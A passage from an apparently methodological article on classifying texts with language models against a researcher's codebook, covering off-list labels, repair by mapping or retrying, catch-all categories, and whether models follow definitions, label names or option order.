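- **Legal labels.** Does the output contain a label from the codebook?
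- **Definition recovery.** If the text to classify is a definition copied from the codebook, does the model return its label?
- **Example recovery.** Does the model correctly label the codebook's own examples?
- **Order.** Does the model give the same labels when the categories appear in reverse or random order?

On BFRS, every model except OLMo did well on the first three tests, and OLMo did so badly overall that Halterman and Keith dropped it. All four models changed some labels when the order changed. The two recovery tests are easy to pass, because the prompt already contains both the text to classify and the information needed to label it.

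The legal-label test is also easy to pass. An output passes if it names two categories or if it contains a real category name inside an invented one. The program that reads the outputs can make the same mistake. Halterman and Keith note in their supplement that it recorded COUNTER_PROTEST as PROTEST in one CCC case.

They therefore checked a sample of Mistral-7B's outputs by hand and counted those that invented a label or gave more than one. They ignored added explanations, which Mistral-7B almost always wrote. Invented or multiple labels appeared in none of the 24 outputs for BFRS, one of 50 for CCC and about 28 of 62 (45%) for the manifestos.

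One manifesto promised immediate permanent residency to new spouses. Mistral-7B labelled the passage IMMEDIATE_PERMANENT_RESIDENCY_FOR_NEW-SPOUSES_POSITIVE, which copies the style of the real labels, including the "_POSITIVE" ending. For a passage on student aid, it answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE" and added that the choice depended on the party's focus. Both labels are on the list, so the rate of off-list labels must be lower than 45%.

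The samples are small, and finding none in 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The 62 manifesto outputs also covered 50 different categories, so rare categories probably had more weight than they would in ordinary use. The high rate could be due to the large number of categories (142) or to the manifesto passages themselves, which were sentence fragments that are hard to interpret out of context.

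### What the ablation can tell us

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the BFRS prompt and measured Mistral-7B's F1. Removing the output reminder lowered it from 0.53 to 0.42. A version missing two components scored 0.46, and one missing four scored 0.43. With only the labels and their definitions left, F1 was 0.20, and with the labels alone it was 0.29.

The reminder clearly mattered for this model, but F1 doesn't show how. Without the reminder, the model may have invented labels, chosen wrong ones from the list, or discussed several categories before settling on one. In the last case, the program would have recorded whichever label came first. The hand-checked BFRS outputs produced with the reminder contained no invented labels, but nobody hand-checked outputs produced without it.

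### Rates in other settings

Later measurements cover different tasks. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, Kasliwal and Singh (2026) fine-tuned three models to assign topics to messages between eBay buyers and sellers. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which of eight emotions a speaker felt. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for JSON in which some fields allowed only values from a fixed list. The schema appeared only in the prompt.

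Two other papers used short rating scales. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models rated responsibility and blame as no, low, medium or high. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), models reviewed papers using a conference's scale, which allows only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10.

| Source | Closed list | Share of outputs | What counted |
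|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Fields in a JSON schema | 0.2% | An off-list value as the main error |
| Kasliwal and Singh | 112 topics | 0.11%, 0.14% and 0.26% | At least one off-list topic |
| *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* | 4 levels | 1.51% | No single label that a program could extract |
| Chun and colleagues | 8 emotions | 2.2% | An off-list emotion |
| *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* | 6 scores | 0% for four models, 56%, 56% and 70% for three | A score that is not on the scale |

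The review scale has only six values but by far the highest rates of off-list answers, so such answers can be frequent even when the list is short. The invalid score was usually 4, a value one would expect on a scale that includes 3 and 5. The models otherwise followed the requested data structure. Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave an invalid score, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave one in 56% of its reviews.

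The emotion labels fit the same explanation. The eight permitted emotions leave out ordinary ones such as pride, gratitude and relief, which the models gave as answers. The most common off-list answer, given ten times, was "sarcasm", which describes a way of speaking rather than a feeling. The labels the eBay models invented, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue", also look as if they could have been on the list. Off-list labels may therefore depend more on whether a list leaves out an obvious answer than on how long it is.

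No experiment here varied the length of a list and counted off-list labels. Kasliwal and Singh varied the length but measured accuracy. Their 8-billion-parameter model's F1, averaged over topics, was 0.474 with 10 topics, 0.555 with 25, 0.582 with 50 and 0.473 with all 112. They compare the first figure with the last and describe a drop of only 0.23%. The rise in between suggests that the choice of topics affected the score more than the number of topics did.

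Larger models were not always better at keeping to the list. The 8-billion-parameter eBay model was more accurate than the 1-billion-parameter model, but it gave off-list topics for 100 of 39,172 messages, compared with 42 for the smaller model. But *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports that smaller models gave more invalid outputs when choosing among standard types of computer security threat. Invalid outputs were also more common without the chat template, the role markers that a chat model expects. They included broken and contradictory answers as well as off-list labels.

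Of these tests, Verma's experiment used the newest models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Only 8 of its 3,997 attempts had an off-list value as the main error, and four of those came from the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because Verma's program recorded only one type of error for each failed attempt, and some attempts apparently had no field with a closed list.

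Format failures were much more common than off-list values in the same experiment, and 681 attempts were wrapped in a code fence. Similarly, 11.6% of the basic emotion outputs were unreadable, about five times the share that named an off-list emotion. A researcher who sees many rejected outputs should therefore check the format before rewriting the categories.

### Instructions and enforcement

A stricter instruction is the easiest remedy, but there is little evidence about how well it works. In *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, Cory and Küpper (2026) instructed a model to copy label names exactly when marking personal data in web traffic, but they did not test the prompt without that instruction. Verma found that a more forceful format instruction lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of code fences from 49% to 34%. This result concerns format rather than labels, and the two sets of questions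 were not matched.

Fine-tuning probably does more to prevent invented labels. The eBay models had learned their 112 topics from about 25,000 conversations, which may explain why they rarely named a topic outside the list. Halterman and Keith's fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.53 to 0.82 on BFRS and from 0.15 to 0.38 on the manifestos, though they did not report how much of the gain came from fewer invented labels. Fine-tuning needs thousands of coded examples, and it worked poorly on codebooks that the model had not been trained on.

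Constrained decoding can rule out off-list labels completely. Halterman and Keith tried a weaker version, which made tokens from the prompt more likely. It helped very slightly on the manifestos and not at all on the other two codebooks. This is weak evidence about enforcing the list, because a model can still build an invented label from tokens in the prompt.

If outputs must match a list exactly, the labels on the list must also be spelled correctly. The BFRS prompt spells one label GUERILLA_ATTACK_ON_GOV_FORCES, while the results table in the supplement spells the first word GUERRILLA. A model that corrected the prompt's spelling would produce an off-list label, even if it had identified the right category.

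### Mapping to the nearest label

Software can repair a misspelled label after the model has answered. Cory and Küpper first check whether each label is on the list. If it isn't, they convert the label and every permitted label into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and choose the permitted label with the most similar embedding:

correct(l) = the permitted label l′ with the highest cos(φ(l), φ(l′))

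Here φ(l) is the embedding of label l, and cos is cosine similarity. If the best match falls below a threshold, the software discards the label or asks the model again. Matching works well for small differences such as "Date of Birth" and "Date of birth". Kasliwal and Singh do something similar for the most frequent invented labels and discard the rest.

The method compares label names without using the text being labeled. In the invented BFRS answers from the first section, the model wrote MOB_VIOLENCE for a story about a riot. The nearest label could be RIOT or VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION. These differ mainly in whether a state force took part, which the name MOB_VIOLENCE doesn't show. The review score of 4 is a simpler case, because it is equally close to 3 (reject) and 5 (borderline reject).

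Chun and colleagues used a published emotion dictionary to help map 44 of the 46 off-list answers to listed emotions. Mapping "frustration" to anger seems safe, but they also mapped "sarcasm" to disgust and "concern" to trust. Even if every mapping had produced the right emotion, average accuracy would have risen by only 2.1 percentage points, so these choices hardly affect their overall results. If off-list answers were as common as they were for review scores, the mapping could determine the result.

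### Asking again

A program can also send the answer back with an error message. Verma allowed up to three more attempts at each step and appended the validation error, which identifies the field and the rule it broke. Of 973 runs, 948 finished, and the other 25 failed because text was too long or an identifier was badly formed. None failed because of an off-list value. This is encouraging, but it rests on very few cases, and Verma did not check whether the corrected values were right.

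The error message has to describe the actual problem. In 32% of Verma's retry messages, the program reported only that it couldn't read the JSON, although the content also broke another rule. Removing the code fence before checking the answer would have revealed the second error. Verma recommends this step but did not test whether it saves attempts.

Asking again has an advantage over mapping because the model can process the story a second time. It requires another call, but at a rate of 0.26%, that is only 26 extra calls in 10,000.

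### What an enforced list hides

An off-list label can be a sign that the list doesn't suit the material. Human coders put the promise to new spouses under MINORITY_GROUPS, a name that barely suggests residency rules. If the list had been enforced, Mistral-7B would have had to choose a permitted label, and the researcher would have had no reason to look at the passage again.

Verma describes a similar case in which identifiers had to start with a letter. A GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue" when asked for an identifier for an entity named after a street address. The answer broke the rule, but the instructions included no guidance on how to handle such names. Enforcing the rule would have produced a valid identifier and left the gap in the instructions unnoticed.

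In *What is a protest anyway?* (2026), Halterman and Keith point out that human coders would ask about an unclear category, while a model can accept it without comment. Restricting the model to the listed categories prevents off-list answers, which are one of the few signs of trouble its output might still contain.

In the hand-checked manifesto outputs, Mistral-7B gave a single permitted label that was right in 11% of cases and one that was wrong in 29%, so it was right about a quarter of the time when it kept to the list. Suppose that enforcing the list made it choose one label for the 45% of outputs that were invalid, and that it did equally well on them. About 12% of all outputs would change from invalid to right, and 33% from invalid to wrong. Accuracy would roughly double, but a program could no longer detect the errors.

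None of the 24 hand-checked BFRS outputs had an invented label, but half had a permitted label that was wrong. Off-list labels can reveal problems with a category list, but counting them is a poor way to estimate how many answers are wrong.

Researchers could keep some of the warning that off-list answers provide by running a few hundred texts without enforcing the list and reading those answers. If the software can access the model's probabilities, it could also record the permitted labels' total probability before masking. A total as low as 0.05 would be a good reason for someone to read the text. These studies tested neither check.

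### Offering "other" or "cannot tell"

The BFRS list already has a catch-all label, OTHER, but Mistral-7B used it badly. The model gave the label to roughly 400 stories, and about 80 of them (20%) belonged there. Those 80 were 28% of the 291 stories that should have been labelled OTHER. The model also put around 8% of the stories that had a proper category in OTHER. It did even worse on some ordinary categories, including attacks by the state on civilians, so the poor result may have little to do with the label being a catch-all.

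The definition of OTHER may be partly responsible. It covers events that are hard to categorize, such as injuries from unexploded bombs, and events where the source of the violence is unclear. In its main example, a man allegedly shoots at his wife and then kills his brother, accusing the two of an affair, so the source is clear. This one entry has to convey that OTHER can mean both "no category fits" and "the story doesn't say enough".

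With separate labels for those two situations, a researcher would know whether to revise the categories or find more material. The second situation occurs in BFRS. Halterman and Keith could not obtain the original newspaper articles, so they used short summaries written by the project's coders, some of which leave out details needed to choose the right label. In their hand-checked samples, 2% to 4% of the texts were damaged or lacked necessary context. "Cannot tell" would be a reasonable answer for many of these, but BFRS has no such label.

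The emotion test had no such option either, although all three human coders agreed on only 14% of the scenarios. People and models had to name one emotion even when a speaker was deliberately hiding their feelings. When a task allows several labels per text, a model can return none. Cory and Küpper told their model to leave out a label when the evidence was too weak, but they did not measure the effect of that instruction.

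An extra label therefore needs to be checked separately. Checking every story that Mistral-7B labeled OTHER would mean reading about 9% of the BFRS stories. This would catch the roughly 330 that belonged under another label, but it would miss about 210 that should have been labeled OTHER but weren't.

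## Does the model apply the category definitions, or react to their names and order?

A model can choose a label from the list, and even the right one, while ignoring its definition. Someone who had never seen the BFRS codebook could still label a market bombing TERRORISM and agree with the human coders. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model is applying the researchers' definitions or relying on the everyday meaning of the names.

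One way to tell whether a model applies the category definitions or reacts to their names and order is to change the codebook, keep the texts the same, and see whether the answers change as they should. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) did this with news texts in which one political actor does something to another. The model had to choose one of 15 labels for the action. In the paper's running example, the Algerian activist Salaheddine Sidhoum goes on hunger strike in prison to protest abuses by the security forces, and the right label is PROTEST. The label would be THREATEN if he had only announced the strike, and YIELD if he had ended it after negotiations.

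They used three tests, which they call probes:

| Probe | Change to the codebook | Right answer for the hunger strike |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The same entries appear in reverse or shuffled order | PROTEST |
| Neutral names | Placeholders such as LABEL_1 replace the names | The placeholder on the protest definition |
| Swapped names | Every definition gets another category's name, and the protest definition gets MOBILIZE | MOBILIZE |

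A model that applies the definitions should pass all three probes. A model that relies on the names should pass the order probe, do badly with placeholders, and keep answering PROTEST after the swap.

### Better definitions and unstable answers

He and colleagues first tested whether fuller definitions help, as measured by macro-F1. This is the plain average of the F1 scores of all 15 categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

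Averaged over four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, macro-F1 was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with a version that added examples and rules for difficult cases. Every model scored highest with the fullest version. When the task was only to tell cooperation from conflict, the gain was much smaller, from 0.893 to 0.914, presumably because the names alone are enough to classify most of those cases.

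The researchers then ran the order probe on 312 texts. Reversing the entries changed 25.5% of the answers with the short definitions and 21.2% with the full ones. Accuracy with the full definitions barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%. The models always picked the most probable token, so random variation is an unlikely cause of the changed answers. Halterman and Keith's models also changed some labels when the order changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help, since 25.6% of the answers still changed.

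When placeholders such as LABEL_7 replaced the category names, the prompt with full definitions gave an F1 of 0.519 (weighted by the number of texts in each category). A prompt with one solved example per category and no definitions gave only 0.152. The models must therefore have used the definitions, because a name like LABEL_7 contains no information about protests.

After the swap, F1 fell to 0.081 with the full definitions and 0.105 with the short ones. The prompt contradicted itself, so these scores are not strong evidence that the models relied on the familiar names. The researchers had renamed the entries but left the old names elsewhere. The instruction at the top still gave PROTEST as the answer for a protest that makes a request, and the sample outputs still used the original labels. In the hunger strike example, the entry called for MOBILIZE while the instruction suggested PROTEST,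 so a careful human coder might have hesitated too. The placeholder version also kept some old names in the instruction and definitions. He and colleagues acknowledge that neither naming probe isolates the effect of familiar meanings.

### When names, definitions and examples disagree

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a similar swap on the three codebooks that Halterman and Keith used. Over ten different swaps, Mistral-7B's answers matched the new name of the right definition for 10.8% of the CCC protest articles and the original label for 55.8%. The corresponding figures were 12.9% and 20.9% for the BFRS stories, and 3.2% and 30.3% for the manifesto passages.

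Random guessing among the eight CCC labels would match the new name 12.5% of the time, so Mistral showed no sign of following the swapped definitions there. On BFRS, 65% of its answers matched neither label. The swap seems to have disrupted the model's classifications more than it revealed a reliance on names. The text of the entries also stayed the same, and some BFRS entries mention other categories by name, so this test probably has some of the same contradictions as He and colleagues' version.

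The next table compares models of different sizes on 200 texts per dataset, with a single swap. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that matched the new name, then the percentage that matched the original label.

| Model | CCC | BFRS | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.5 / 56.0 | 6.0 / 15.5 | 3.0 / 28.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5 / 29.0 | 4.0 / 8.5 | 2.5 / 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.0 / 45.5 | 18.0 / 32.5 | 7.0 / 31.5 |
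| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 / 57.0 | 24.5 / 45.0 | 0.0 / 49.5 |

The 70-billion-parameter model followed the new definitions most often on BFRS and never on the manifestos. It also kept the original label more often than any smaller model on all three datasets. A larger model apparently associates the category names more strongly with particular meanings, which helps only when the researchers' definitions match those meanings.

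Fine-tuning on human-coded texts made Mistral-7B even more likely to give the original labels. On BFRS, it matched them 29 points more often under the swaps, with no reliable change in how often it followed the new definitions. A fine-tuned model may therefore keep applying the old rule after someone edits the codebook.

Mishra and colleagues also compared six prompts that gave the model different information. The examples in these prompts were the human-coded texts most similar to the one in question. These are the weighted F1 scores on BFRS:

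| Information in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Label names | 0.449 | 0.591 |
| Codebook | 0.548 | 0.704 |
| 20 similar examples | 0.778 | 0.805 |
| Label names and the same examples | 0.757 | 0.808 |
| Codebook and the same examples | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Codebook and two examples per category | 0.719 | 0.767 |

Once the prompt contained similar examples, adding the codebook did not improve the score on BFRS. Most of the gain from the examples did not require a language model, since taking the most common label among the 20 examples scored 0.760.

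To find out what determines the answer in a conflict, the researchers swapped two labels on the examples, such as ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM, without changing the texts. They counted how many of the answers that had used either label switched to the other.

| Model | Prompt | CCC | BFRS | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Examples only | 64% | 70% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | Examples and original codebook | 44% | 65% | 26% |
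| Llama-3.3-70B | Examples only | 69% | 89% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Examples and original codebook | 20% | 79% | 9% |

On BFRS, both models mostly followed the examples over the codebook. On the other two datasets, the larger model kept to the codebook's original labels in most cases. This difference may be partly because the BFRS prompts contained 20 examples, compared with 10 for CCC and 8 for the manifestos.

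When the researchers swapped the definitions but left the examples unchanged, Llama-3.3-70B scored only 0.392 on BFRS against the new labels. Relabelling the examples to match raised the score to 0.793, close to its score with the original codebook. Anyone who revises a definition should therefore check that the example labels still match it.

The category names also mattered, at least for CCC, where the exchanged labels were PROTEST and RALLY. When the definitions were swapped but the examples were unchanged, replacing the familiar names with neutral ones raised Mistral's score from 0.221 to 0.480 and Llama's from 0.279 to 0.454. On BFRS, the same change added only about 0.03.

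All six prompts in the first comparison told the model to use only the provided labels, once in the system message and again in the closing reminder. No version stated the rule only once, so the experiment can't show whether the repetition helped. The main text mentions controls for prompt placement, but the appendix reports none. Even with the rule stated twice, 4.7% of Mistral's BFRS outputs in the codebook-only condition contained no label that the program could match to the list. With examples alone, the figure for the manifestos was 16.4%, but that prompt never listed the "provided labels".

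### When the codebook or the reference label is at fault

A model that applies the definitions faithfully can still disagree with the human coders. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, had Llama-3.3-70B label BFRS stories, found the categories with the most striking errors, and read five to ten stories for each pattern of error. They sorted the causes into four kinds:

- **Model error.** The codebook clearly supports the human label, and the model gave another one.
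- **Codebook defect.** The entries are vague or contradict each other, and clearer wording would fix them.
- **Reference-label issue.** The codebook supports the model's answer, or near-identical texts have different human labels.
- **Substantive issue.** Nobody can settle the case without a new decision about what the category means.

The category OTHER had the lowest F1, and 30% of the stories that belonged there were labeled ASSASSINATION. Tai and Li traced this to two defects in the category definitions. The entry for OTHER mostly describes what the category is not. The entry for ASSASSINATION requires deliberate targeting, but a later sentence applies the label whenever someone finds a body with bullet wounds, so a model that labeled an unexplained killing ASSASSINATION was following that sentence.

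They rewrote both entries and tested the new wording on 1,045 other stories. F1 rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for OTHER and from 0.725 to 0.771 for RIOT, whose entry they had not rewritten. The revision reduced a particular confusion, but average F1 over all twelve categories barely changed (0.731 to 0.734).

The human labels for attacks by the state on civilians looked inconsistent. In one story, police destroyed four hideouts of a militant commander, and the label was an attack on civilians. In another, helicopter gunships destroyed at least three militant hideouts, and the label was an attack on armed groups. The model labeled both stories, and four similar ones, as attacks on armed groups. Tai and Li left this entry unchanged because rewording it to match such labels would raise the score without making the rule clearer.

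Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 0.805 on this category, while the much larger Llama model scored 0.597 without fine-tuning. Mistral may have learned habits of the original coders that are not in the codebook. That would fit Mishra and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning reinforces the old labels but does little to help models apply the definitions.

Tai and Li also hid the category names. Llama's average F1 on the original codebook fell only from 0.720 to 0.689, so the model could work largely from the definitions. Without the names, F1 fell from 0.404 to 0.235 for OTHER but rose from 0.667 to 0.804 for RIOT. The everyday meaning of "riot" may have misled the model, since BFRS also uses the label for clashes between groups that are not political.

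Wording that helps one model can hurt another. The BFRS revisions, which Tai and Li developed from Llama's errors, also helped Gemma-4-31B with OTHER and RIOT. But in a codebook about politicians claiming credit for European decisions, a revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 on the edited category by 0.044 and lowered Llama's average F1 by 0.035.

### The order of options in multiple-choice questions

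There is more evidence about order from multiple-choice questions, where the options play the part of the category list. Much of the older work used models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the usual test on newer ones. They put the right answer to every question in the knowledge test MMLU at A, then at B, C and D, and measured

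spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy across the four positions

The table shows the spread in percentage points, without the models' built-in reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

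Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to position. The smallest model was clearly the most sensitive, but Qwen3-235B had a larger spread than Qwen3-32B in both direct conditions, so size predicts sensitivity only roughly. Step-by-step answers reduced the spread more consistently than size did. The spread also depended on language. With step-by-step answers, GPT-5.2's spread was 20.8 points in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2's built-in reasoning reduced its spread further but required more computation and slowed its answers.

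*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) found that the order of answer options had very little effect on models that reason before answering. Ku shuffled the five options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, and no model's accuracy changed by more than a percentage point. For the six larger models, between 0.5% and 6.2% of answers switched between right and wrong. For two small models, the figures were 25% and 30%.

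Ku attributes the small models' changes to randomness. Ku's repeated runs support this, since the small models gave the same answer in all five runs of the same prompt on only 35% and 45% of the questions. Ku's stated reason, that gains and losses were about equal, is weaker evidence because a model that prefers option A would also gain and lose about equally when the options are shuffled.

Recent models are less consistent when they classify without reasoning. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", and relabelled the examples to match. The reversal changed the sentiment that models assigned to between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of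 the sentences.

This reversal changes both the order of the categories and the meaning of each number, so it combines an order probe with a swap. Wang and colleagues also compared its effect with the random variation between reruns of the same prompt. With random draws, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none of its ratings when they reran the prompt and 10.5% when they reversed the scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16% and 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of reversing the scale clearly exceeded this variation in six of the ten models.

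Reasoning probably explains part of the difference between these results and Ku's. The tasks also differ, since a law school question has one defensible answer, while many film reviews fall between "negative" and "very negative". BFRS stories on the border between two entries are more like the film reviews.

### Shuffling and averaging

The standard remedy is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and combine the answers, either by majority vote or by averaging each label's probability:

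average p(label) = (p(label | order 1) + … + p(label | order M)) / M

If M covers every possible order, no label can gain from its position. But K options have K! orders, which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and about 479 million for the twelve BFRS categories. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) calls voting over every order impractical for real-time answers and proposes a version that takes less compute because it reuses stored calculations.

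A codebook has too many possible orders to test them all. Moving the first entry to the end, eleven times in a row, gives twelve orders, including the original, in which each entry occupies each position once. Using all twelve for 10,000 BFRS stories would raise the input from about 21 million tokens to 254 million, although caching would cut the cost. These rotations would not remove every effect of order, since most entries keep the same neighbours.

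Corrections that need less computation have not worked reliably. Wang and colleagues tried two methods that estimate a model's built-in preference for certain labels and correct for it, but neither reduced the effect of label order. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, instead trained models to give consistent answers across different orders. They report much less bias on seven benchmarks, with accuracy still high. This method needs extra computation once, during training, instead of for every answer, but it only works if the user can train the model.

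Running the codebook in just two orders doubles the computation and shows which answers depend on the order. A person can then read the stories on which the two runs disagree. If the runs disagreed at the 21.2% rate that He and colleagues found for small models, that would be 2,120 stories out of 10,000. Agreement between the runs would not prove that the model applied the definitions, because a model that relied only on the category names could give the same answer in both.
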